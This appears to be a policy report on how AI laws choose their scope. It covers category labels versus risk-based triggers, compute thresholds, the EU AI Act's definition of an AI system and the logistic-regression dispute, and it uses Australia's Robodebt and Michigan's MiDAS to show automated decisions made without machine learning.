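# Category Labels and Risk Properties as Triggers for AI Oversight

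## How a law decides which AI it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties such as testing a product before sale, publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents, or explaining a decision to the person it affects. No such law covers every computer program, so its drafters have to specify a condition, called the trigger, that determines which products and companies it covers. A company whose product does not meet the trigger has no duties under that law, however much harm the product could do.

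Many AI laws use the name of a technology as the trigger for oversight. "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model" (roughly, one of the most capable models of its day) are category labels. Each names a class of technology, and the law's duties apply to everything in that class. A legislature can instead attach duties to a risk property, a feature that itself bears on harm, such as the ability to break into computers or power over people's welfare benefits. Labels and risk properties often cover the same products, but they can differ, for example when a small program has power over thousands of households or a very large model is unable to do anything dangerous.

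The choice of trigger also determines who bears the burden of complying with the law. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe the design problem as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. They want each company's burden to be proportionate to the risk it creates. An overly broad trigger imposes paperwork on firms that endanger nobody, but if the trigger is too narrow, no one is responsible for some real dangers.

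### The word, the definition, the proxy and the risk

A trigger usually has four parts that people tend to conflate in public debate: the word in the law, its legal definition, a proxy inside the definition, and the risk that led the legislature to act. A proxy is something easy to measure that legislators use in place of that risk.

In American banking law, the label is "systemically important", and the definition covers banks above a certain size. The proxy is total assets, with a threshold of $250 billion, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a model of how regulators single out a few firms for closer scrutiny. The risk is that one bank's failure will bring down others. Assets are listed on a balance sheet, so they are easier to measure than contagion, which is hard to see before it happens. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, below the threshold,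 and was never labelled systemically important. But when it failed in March 2023, federal regulators judged that its failure posed a systemic risk and invoked an exception to protect all of its depositors.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. It also uses the phrase "systemic risk", applied to general-purpose AI models, and its default proxy for that risk is the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Critics of such a provision may object to different parts of it. One might think the threshold is too low, another that computation is a poor measure of danger at any threshold, and a third that the law should address a different risk.

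A government can change the word and leave the other parts alone, as the United States did in 2026. On September 29, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. The order instead uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which broadly covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so a program that predicts which emails are spam would plausibly count as Super Intelligence.

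The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, concluded that the order changes federal terminology but that the scope of federal law stays the same unless Congress amends the statutes. Existing regulations, contracts and grants stand as written, and the new name gave no company a new legal duty. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change in wording, counted 45 uses of "AI" on AI.gov on October 2 and none of "Super Intelligence". By October 29 the site was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI".

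The new term did create some legal work. Dickey (2026) warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations now have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings and to different ones in others. Newsom told California's agencies to keep the older term, so a company that deals with both governments will see both terms used for the same product. "Superintelligence" was also already used in Congress to mean one type of AI. Less than a week before the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a proposal to ban that type. Under the order's definition, the ban would also cover software such as spam filters.

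The legal definition may still change to match the new term. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition close to the term's ordinary meaning, any law that relied on it could end up covering only a handful of the most capable systems. Outsiders might mistake that substantive change for more of the same rebranding.

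### Why lawmakers accept rules that miss

Some mismatch between a law's definition and the risk behind it is normal, and *Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, explains why. In Schauer's account, a rule joins a factual condition to a justification, which is the goal the rule serves. The condition is a generalisation, because the cases it picks out usually, but not always, bear on that goal. Schauer's example is a restaurant that bans dogs to spare its diners annoyance. The ban is over-inclusive, meaning it covers things that lack the risk, because it keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table. It is also under-inclusive, meaning it misses things that have the risk, because it does not keep out a diner with a loud radio.

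The owner could tell the doorman to forget about dogs and keep out whatever would annoy people. Schauer argues that the restaurant would then have no rule. If the doorman may set the condition aside whenever it fails to serve the goal, he is deciding every case by the goal, and the condition makes no difference. People who follow a rule follow it even where it gives the wrong result. In return, customers know in advance whether they can bring a dog, and the doorman can decide quickly. Schauer also treats rules as a way of allocating power. An owner who distrusts the doorman's judgement may accept the rule's mistakes, expecting the doorman's own to be worse.

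AI regulators have reason to worry about who decides whether a law applies to a company, because it is often the company itself. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York, where firms judged for themselves whether it applied to them and researchers found little visible sign of compliance. Using a condition that outsiders can check takes away some of the company's discretion, even if the condition matches the risk less well.

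The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) analyzes the same problem in terms of costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. He distinguishes rules from standards by when a law gets its content. With a rule, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts, such as by banning driving above 55 miles per hour. With a standard, they forbid "excessive speed" and a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write because someone has to find the right speed limit in advance. Standards are harder to follow and apply because drivers have to guess what a court would think and courts have to repeat the analysis in each case.

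If a question will arise thousands of times in much the same form, answering it once in advance takes less work than answering it case by case. If cases are rare and unlike one another, lawmakers who write a detailed rule will work out many answers that nobody ever needs. People are also more likely to act on a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than on a standard whose content is settled only after the event.

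Under this test, two features of advanced AI favour a standard: only a few companies train the largest models, and the models differ from year to year. But each of those companies must decide how much to spend on safety before it knows how a court would judge the result, which favours a rule.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, a distinction that *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates. A rule can be detailed, with different speed limits for each road, vehicle and kind of weather, and a judge applying a standard can be crude, looking at little besides the speedometer reading. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity. A legislature can make a rule fit more closely by adding detail, but this takes more research beforehand and makes the law harder to read.

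A threshold is one of the simpler ways for a law to decide which AI it covers. Bommasani and colleagues define it as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a set value, so that entities above the value face more regulatory scrutiny than entities below it. They give two reasons why thresholds are imperfect. First, most risks vary continuously, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Second, a threshold needs a measurable quantity, even when nobody can fully measure the underlying risk. The mismatch between the measured quantity and the risk is the more serious problem. The sharp cutoff mostly causes errors near the threshold, which a small adjustment would correct, but a bad proxy can place a very dangerous product far below any threshold a legislature would consider.

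For AI they sort the candidate quantities into four groups:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, in money or computation
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
- the model's impact, such as how many people or businesses use it

By default, they advise picking the quantity that matches the law's aim. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt small firms, and one that fears misuse of a particular ability can base coverage on tests of that ability.

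Practical limits push lawmakers toward proxies for risk, such as the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate that amount before training begins, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. The timing matters because a law can hardly require care over training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. Quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify them, and none is best on every count. For example, an outside laboratory may be able to repeat a test of a model's abilities, but it would need to monitor the developer's computers to confirm how much computation went into training.

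### Models, systems, scaffolds and training compute

Much of the difficulty in defining AI in law comes from deciding exactly what the definition should cover. A model is the trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. A modern language model consists of a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts, and a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The model alone cannot open a web page or send an email.

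A system is one or more models together with the software, tools and interface through which people use them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT models produce its answers. One model can be part of hundreds of systems that different companies sell, from a homework helper to a tool for screening tenants. The company that trained the model may know little about most of those systems.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A scaffold for programming might give the model a description of a bug, run the code the model writes, return any error messages, and repeat until the code works. The numbers inside the model stay the same, but the whole system can finish tasks that the model would fail in a single attempt.

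Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. The training total excludes inference compute, which is the computation used to run the finished model. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, though how far that link holds is disputed.

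### Five test systems

This report tests every trigger on the same five hypothetical systems. Each system separates features that usually go together.

The large harmless model took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, which is 20 times the European threshold for systemic risk. Testers have looked for dangerous abilities in it and found none. The efficient dangerous model took 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and it is excellent at hacking. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would focus on the harmless one.

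The assembled system joins several models, each trained with 2×10^24 FLOP. Each model is weak alone, and testing any one of them would reveal little of concern. The scaffold makes the combined system strong by dividing the work among the models and combining their results. Anyone applying a trigger must first decide whether to examine the individual models or the whole system.

The remaining two are tiny by comparison, and their risk comes from the decisions people hand over to them. The benefits rule program applies rules written by officials to 100,000 welfare claims. It learned nothing from data, so its training compute is zero, but if one of its rules counts a claimant's income twice, it will repeat the mistake in every claim that rule applies to. The hiring score is a small statistical formula that ranks job applicants. An ordinary laptop could derive it from a firm's past records, and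 it might fit on a page. Either program can leave a person without an income, but only the hiring score was derived from data.

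## What counts as an "AI system"

The European Union's AI Act covers the hiring score but not the benefits rule program. Apart from a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the Act's duties apply only to an "AI system" as defined in Article 3(1). A program outside that definition is not subject to the Act's bans, its requirements for high-risk uses or its transparency rules.

### The elements of Article 3(1)

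Officials split the definition into seven elements in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). An AI system:

1. is machine-based
2. operates with some level of autonomy
3. may adapt after deployment
4. has explicit or implicit objectives
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions
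7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs

Most elements of the definition exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any hardware or software, and even biological material if it computes. Adaptiveness is optional, because the legislators wrote "may". The objectives don't have to be written down, since an observer can deduce them from how the system behaves. The outputs can be almost anything a program produces for people, and affecting a flow of data counts as influence.

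The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, but this excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout. A system that produces an output by itself meets the condition, even if a person types in the input. The benefits rule program meets it because a clerk enters a claimant's income and the program calculates the amount to pay.

The program therefore meets every element except, perhaps, inference. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers build the system, rather than in the everyday sense in which any program that calculates an answer from its input infers something. A spam filter qualifies because, during training, it derives a method for sorting new emails from examples that people have marked as spam or not spam. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, contrasts such systems with software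 that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

A system can meet the definition either by learning from data or by using logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which experts write down facts and rules and the system reasons from them. The Commission's example of the second kind is the early generation of expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge supplied by doctors. So a program that contains only handwritten rules can still be an AI system if it reasons with them instead of merely executing them. The Commission does not apply this distinction consistently, because later in the same guidelines it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules.

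### From a list of techniques to a verb

The Commission's original 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software built with at least one technique listed in Annex I and able to generate outputs for objectives set by humans. The definition did not use the word "infers". Annex I had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The hiring score would easily have qualified. Some critics complained that the law would apply to every use of Bayesian statistics. Schuett (2019), in a version of *Defining the scope of AI regulations* revised after the proposal appeared, calls this a misreading, because most of the duties applied only to the high-risk uses in a second list.

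The rest of the 2021 wording closely resembled a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and it did not require inference either. The OECD revised it on November 8, 2023 to keep it technically accurate, including for generative AI, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the new wording, objectives can be implicit, outputs can include content, and the system "infers" how to generate its outputs.

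The EU's legislators adopted this wording almost unchanged in the final Act and dropped the list of techniques. The OECD observes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The legislators' one structural change was to move this observation into the definition, which made autonomy a condition that a system has to meet.

Without a list, the Act depends less on the techniques of 2021, but engineers no longer have a list to consult. The Commission's guidelines have since restored part of it. Their examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches repeat the second group of Annex I nearly word for word and add search and optimisation from the third. They leave out statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, and the sharpest dispute over the definition has been about a statistical method.

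### The guidelines and their exclusions

The Commission published the guidelines on February 6, 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They exclude four classes of system:

- Mathematical optimisation: systems that speed up or approximate established methods of calculation. In one example, a learned model stands in for the slow physics of clouds inside a weather simulation. In another, it predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth.
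- Basic data processing: software that follows fixed instructions, such as a spreadsheet, a database search for last month's customers, or a chart of sales by region.
- Classical heuristics: rules of thumb that find good answers without learning from data. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates each position by a preset formula.
- Simple prediction: forecasts that a basic statistical rule could match, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

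No single principle connects these exclusions. The Commission excludes the weather model for its purpose, the spreadsheet for its method and the temperature forecast for its modest performance. The chess program is especially hard to classify, because it looks ahead through moves, which is a search method, and the Commission lists search methods among the techniques that make a system AI. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, finds the first exclusion odd as well, since many AI tools only solve optimisation problems.

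Much more money depends on whether the Act covers logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The Commission's paragraph on optimisation mentions linear and logistic regression in a sentence that can mean either that systems using these methods fall outside the Act, or only that systems for speeding them up do. The day before the guidelines were published, Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that Commission departments were arguing over this and had delayed the guidelines. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) pointed out that lenders commonly use logistic regression for consumer credit, so the broader exclusion would free many systems from the high-risk duties.

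The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued for the narrow exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system run faster from adjustments to its model for making decisions. Using logistic regression to decide about people involves the second kind, so ICCL concludes that the Act applies. The group also found a contradiction. Under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission concedes that the excluded optimisation systems can infer, but maintains that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* makes the same objection.

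ICCL's interpretation fits the rest of the law better. Fitting a credit score to past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, matches the Commission's description of supervised learning. The Act's list of high-risk uses expressly includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as a significant focus for the financial sector. It would be strange to list credit scoring and then exempt one of the main ways of doing it. Still, a bank that wants the exemption can point to a sentence in the guidelines that seems to grant it.

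The Commission also suggests that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing. ICCL replies that a method's age should be irrelevant, and Linklaters sees no principled basis for the suggestion. If regulators followed it, the Act would cover fewer of today's techniques as they aged, even if they still caused the same harm.

When the Commission published the guidelines, it promised to update them as necessary (European Commission, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). It formally adopted them on July 29, 2025, with the passages that ICCL had criticised still in place, and does not appear to have revised them since. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, May 2026) rely on the text adopted in July 2025. Legislators also left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged in the Digital Omnibus,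 the 2026 amendment to the Act, whose final text rewords another definition in Article 3 and adds two about company size (Council of the EU, 2026).

### Two credit scores

Suppose two lenders, A and B, estimate each applicant's probability of default, p, with the same formula:

z = −3 + 0.8m + 0.03d − 0.1y

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here m is the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past two years, d is their debt as a percentage of annual income, and y is the number of years they have been in their current job. Both lenders refuse anyone whose p is above 20%.

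An applicant with one missed payment, debts worth 30% of income and eight years in the same job has a z of −2.1 and a p of about 11%, so both lenders approve the loan. If the same person had changed jobs last week, y would be 0, z would be −1.3 and p would be about 21%, so both would refuse.

Lender A got its weights by running a logistic regression on 20,000 past loans. The procedure searched for the weights that made the recorded defaults and repayments most probable, and the lender rounded the results. At lender B, an official typed in the same four numbers based on long experience.

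If ICCL is right about regression, Article 3(1) covers A's score because A derived its model from data. It does not cover B's, because a person chose every number and the program only does the arithmetic. An inspector who had both programs but no records of their development could not tell which one the Act regulates, since the code might be identical. It is unclear whether the Act would cover B's score if B's official had copied the weights from a formula that A had published. A person would still have typed them in, but they would have come from data. The Commission's emphasis on how a system is built suggests that the Act would apply, though the guidelines do not address such a case.

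Suppose each lender scores 50,000 people and wrongly refuses 1,000 who would have repaid. The refused applicants are equally badly off at either lender, but the high-risk duties protect only A's applicants. This difference is hard to defend if harm is what matters, because a duty to measure the score's error rate or explain a refusal is equally valuable at both lenders.

The origin of the weights does affect where the fault is likely to be. A's records may describe only people whom it approved in the past, and its weights may change whenever it repeats the regression on newer loans. B's mistakes come from the official's assumptions. A duty to check the training data therefore makes sense for A but not for B, which has none. But legislators can deal with that difference without exempting B altogether. Article 10(6), as amended in 2026, already does so for high-risk AI systems built without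 training a model, such as expert systems, by applying the data quality rules only to the data used to test them. The same arrangement would suit B.

### The benefits rule program and the hiring score

The benefits rule program resembles lender B's score. It executes rules that officials wrote, so recital 12 places it outside the Act. The 100,000 claims it handles do not affect this classification, even though automated arithmetic in Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts that did great harm.

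The program's supplier could bring it within the Act by rebuilding it as an expert system, which would store the officials' rules as separate statements and use a reasoning engine to work out which of them apply to each claimant. All 100,000 results would stay the same, including those that count income twice, but the new version would reason from encoded knowledge, which the Commission treats as inference. The reverse conversion would take an expert system out of the Act.

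The hiring score counts as an AI system, like lender A's, because someone derived its formula from a firm's past records. The Commission even uses a candidate to hire as an example of a recommendation. But a cruder score might be exempt, such as one that ranks applicants by how long, on average, past employees from the same postcode stayed with the firm. This score amounts to a table of averages, and the Commission excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can achieve. It would probably be less accurate than a regression and less fair to people from poor districts, yet its crudeness would count in favour of exempting it. A regulator could answer that the Commission's examples concern temperatures, share prices and shop sales, and that nobody meant the exclusion for decisions about people.

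The definition is easy to apply to the other three test systems, but it does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. The large harmless model, the efficient dangerous model and the components of the assembled system all learned from data, so any product built from them is an AI system, just as a spam filter is.

### Schuett's case against the term

Schuett, a legal scholar, thinks that legislators should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. His argument has four premises:

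1. Legislators should use a term to set a law's scope only if they can define it well enough for that purpose.
2. A good legal definition is neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It is also precise, understandable, practicable (officials can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have) and flexible enough to survive technical change.
3. Existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements.
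4. New definitions would fail too, because the term will always take in systems with very different risks.

He derives the second premise from constitutional and legal principles. EU law must not go further than its aims require, which counts against over-inclusion. People must also be able to find out their obligations, which counts against vagueness. American courts can strike down a statute if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning.

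For the third premise, he examines definitions by computer scientists, lawyers and governments. Many cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Definitions that require a system to achieve its goals exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, even though that failure makes it dangerous. Others define AI by comparison with human intelligence, a concept that is itself disputed.

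He proposes that laws refer to a system's technique, use, capabilities, or some combination of these instead of "AI". One of his examples is facial recognition that is based on supervised learning and used for law enforcement. He assesses the alternatives against the same requirements and admits that the scoring is subjective.

| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
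|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett's own scoring shows that none of the alternatives avoids under-inclusion, and only a definition by use avoids over-inclusion. The alternatives' main advantage is clarity. The dispute over logistic regression supports him on this point. Nobody doubted that the banks were using that method, and the Commission's departments could disagree only because they had to decide whether it counted as AI.

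His argument for mentioning techniques is weaker. He suggests that a recruiting system based on a simple statistical approach would pose less risk than one based on supervised learning. But a regression on past hires is both a simple statistical approach and supervised learning, and the two credit scores do equal harm although only one of them involves learning. His better suggestion is to ask whether a system makes decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, a test already in EU data protection law. That test would cover both lenders and the benefits rule program.

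Some lawyers object that courts already handle many vague legal terms. Schuett answers that "AI" is vaguer than most legal terms, and that if the problem is left to judges, they will have to solve it instead.

A more substantial objection is that learned systems are harder to inspect. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this as a reason the EU needs special rules. It says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether they were treated unfairly. That is a serious problem with a model made of billions of numbers, but Lender A's formula has only four, and anyone can work out what each contributes to a refusal. A handwritten program with thousands of interacting rules, by contrast, can be too complex for its own maintainers to understand. Learning does remove one source of explanation, since B's official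 can say why a missed payment adds 0.8, while A can only point to its records. This is a reason to demand more documentation from those who train models, but not a reason to leave everyone else unregulated.

Others value a general definition because countries can share it. The EU's legislators wrote in Recital 12 that their definition should closely follow the work of international organisations, for legal certainty and international convergence. A company that sells in many countries would benefit from classifying its products only once. So far, though, the definitions agree only loosely. The American statutory definition, which Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" also uses, opens with the OECD's 2019 wording, so it still refers to human-defined objectives, whereas the EU's definition allows implicit ones. The American definition also describes inference differently, as turning what a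 system perceives into models and using those models to work out options. The benefits rule program makes decisions for objectives that people set but builds no model of anything, so an American lawyer could argue either way about whether it counts as an AI system. In the EU, Recital 12 excludes it. Governments could also share a definition for statistics and technical standards without making duties depend on it.

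The strongest objection to Schuett's argument is that meeting the EU's definition does not by itself create any duties. A system must also fall under a ban, a high-risk use or a transparency rule, and the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties. An over-inclusive definition therefore does little harm, since the spam filter can count as AI without any duties following. Schuett partly accepts this. He called the term "AI system" in the 2021 proposal an "empty shell", because the lists of techniques and uses determined what the law covered.

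That description no longer fits, because the legislators removed the list of techniques and the definition now relies on the word "infers" instead. Later filters can correct over-inclusion, but they cannot bring back a system that the first filter removed. Lender B's score evaluates creditworthiness, as the entry in the high-risk list requires, but that entry applies only to AI systems. Because the score does not count as one, regulators never consider its purpose.

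## Automated decisions made without machine learning

The EU's AI Act does not cover Lender B's hand-coded credit score, although it leads to loan refusals just as a learned score does. Governments have made decisions on a much larger scale with software that applies rules written by people. One such program in Australia unlawfully billed about 433,000 people, and another in Michigan led to about 44,000 fraud findings that the state later reversed.

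### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The benefits depended on how much a person earned in each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings to the department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, sets out how the process worked:

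1. Take the person's employment income for the whole year from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for a given fortnight. If the average is higher, infer that they under-reported.
4. Invite the person to prove otherwise.
5. If they fail to, demand repayment of the benefits that the inferred income would have ruled out.

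The error comes from the second step. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The real rates were different. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings and receives $6,500.

Her income for the year is $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight. Someone who earned $800 would be entitled to only $150, because 500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = 150. The process therefore calculates that she received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $4,550, although she owes nothing.

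Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but it can misstate the income of the many people on benefits who have casual jobs or work for only part of the year. An expert witness to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The department also pursued debts from as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed five-year-old payslips to show they did not owe the money.

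Deanna Amato, a government worker, received a bill for $2,754. After she sued, the department recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). The department had already taken her full tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully by averaging her income, adding a 10% penalty and seizing the refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

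The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then published documents about what officials had known, which led to a new claim that they had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the court approved a second settlement in June 2026 of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Some of that money is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death. The simplest payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according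 to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

A law with the EU's definition of an AI system would almost certainly not have covered Robodebt. Officials chose every step, and the calculation needed little more than division and subtraction. The Royal Commission described it as a "system of business rules" that could not depart from specified actions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but only if they are AI systems.

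Australia's social security law made the scheme illegal without any need for an AI law, because it already required officials to consider what people had actually earned in each fortnight. But it took more than four years to stop the scheme under that law. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and wrongly stated that no new legislation was necessary. A tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation.

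Duties like those in AI laws might have exposed the problem sooner. If the department had been required to test its calculation on people whose payslips it already held, it would have found the false debts before it sent any bills. A duty to assess its own risks might have helped less, since officials who left averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have left it out of a risk assessment too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automation, with published business rules that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

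### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, around 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system identified fraud. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a person's claim for benefits, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. It automatically made a finding of intentional fraud if the person didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also stated that any false information was unintentional.

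MiDAS then sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person did not appeal or pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could also take part of their wages. Arithmetic can show whether someone was overpaid, but fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no means of determining.

Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits by July 2013. In May 2014, after a former employer alleged that she had quit voluntarily, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

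Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also averaged people's income, spreading a person's wages over a whole quarter and treating the result as evidence that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. When the agency reviewed 14,454 cases in early 2017, it reversed 6,872 of them and traced 72% of those reversals to averaging, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

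The share of wrong findings depends on which cases one counts. An early review of 22,427 cases overturned 93% of them, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the person had not appealed:

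| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Many still had to repay the benefits, but the fraud accusations and penalties were wrong. The table also doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have been different from the rest. The investigators were still wrong 44% of the time. The court noted that staff could decide cases by applying the same "logic trees" as the software, and staff who have to follow those rules will repeat the software's mistakes.

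The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed decision rules that the agency supplied, so the EU's definition would probably exclude it. It executed its logic trees step by step and did not reason from a store of knowledge, though a lawyer could argue that the trees amounted to an expert system.

Other laws did apply, but the cases took years. The agency ended its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and settled a federal lawsuit in 2017. People whose property the state had seized brought another case, arguing that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive money damages, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. A $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement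 Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Cahoo and three others also sued two agency supervisors, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the supervisors were not liable because the four had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

Michigan's legislature also added a provision to the *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) that barred future findings of fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" and required a staff member to examine the facts independently. The provision applied to any computer program, so nobody had to decide whether MiDAS was AI.

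### A label based on decisions

"Automated decision-making" is a broader label than "AI system". It means using software to make decisions or, in some versions, to help people make them. An Australian parliamentary committee observed in *Chapter 5* that the practice predates AI and includes traditional programs that calculate a rate of payment from a formula. Three prominent versions of the label differ in who must comply, how much the software has to decide and which decisions count.

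Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers the broadest range of technology. It applies to anything that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, and it lists rules-based systems alongside regression and neural networks. But it binds only federal departments, and only when they use a system for administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It also excludes systems that departments acquired before April 2020, which may include many old programs with handwritten rules.

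A department must fill in a questionnaire about the system and publish the results. The score places the system in one of four levels, from level I for brief and easily reversible effects to level IV for irreversible ones. The software can make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV. The department must also check regularly that the results comply with the law behind the program, which would have been directly relevant to Robodebt.

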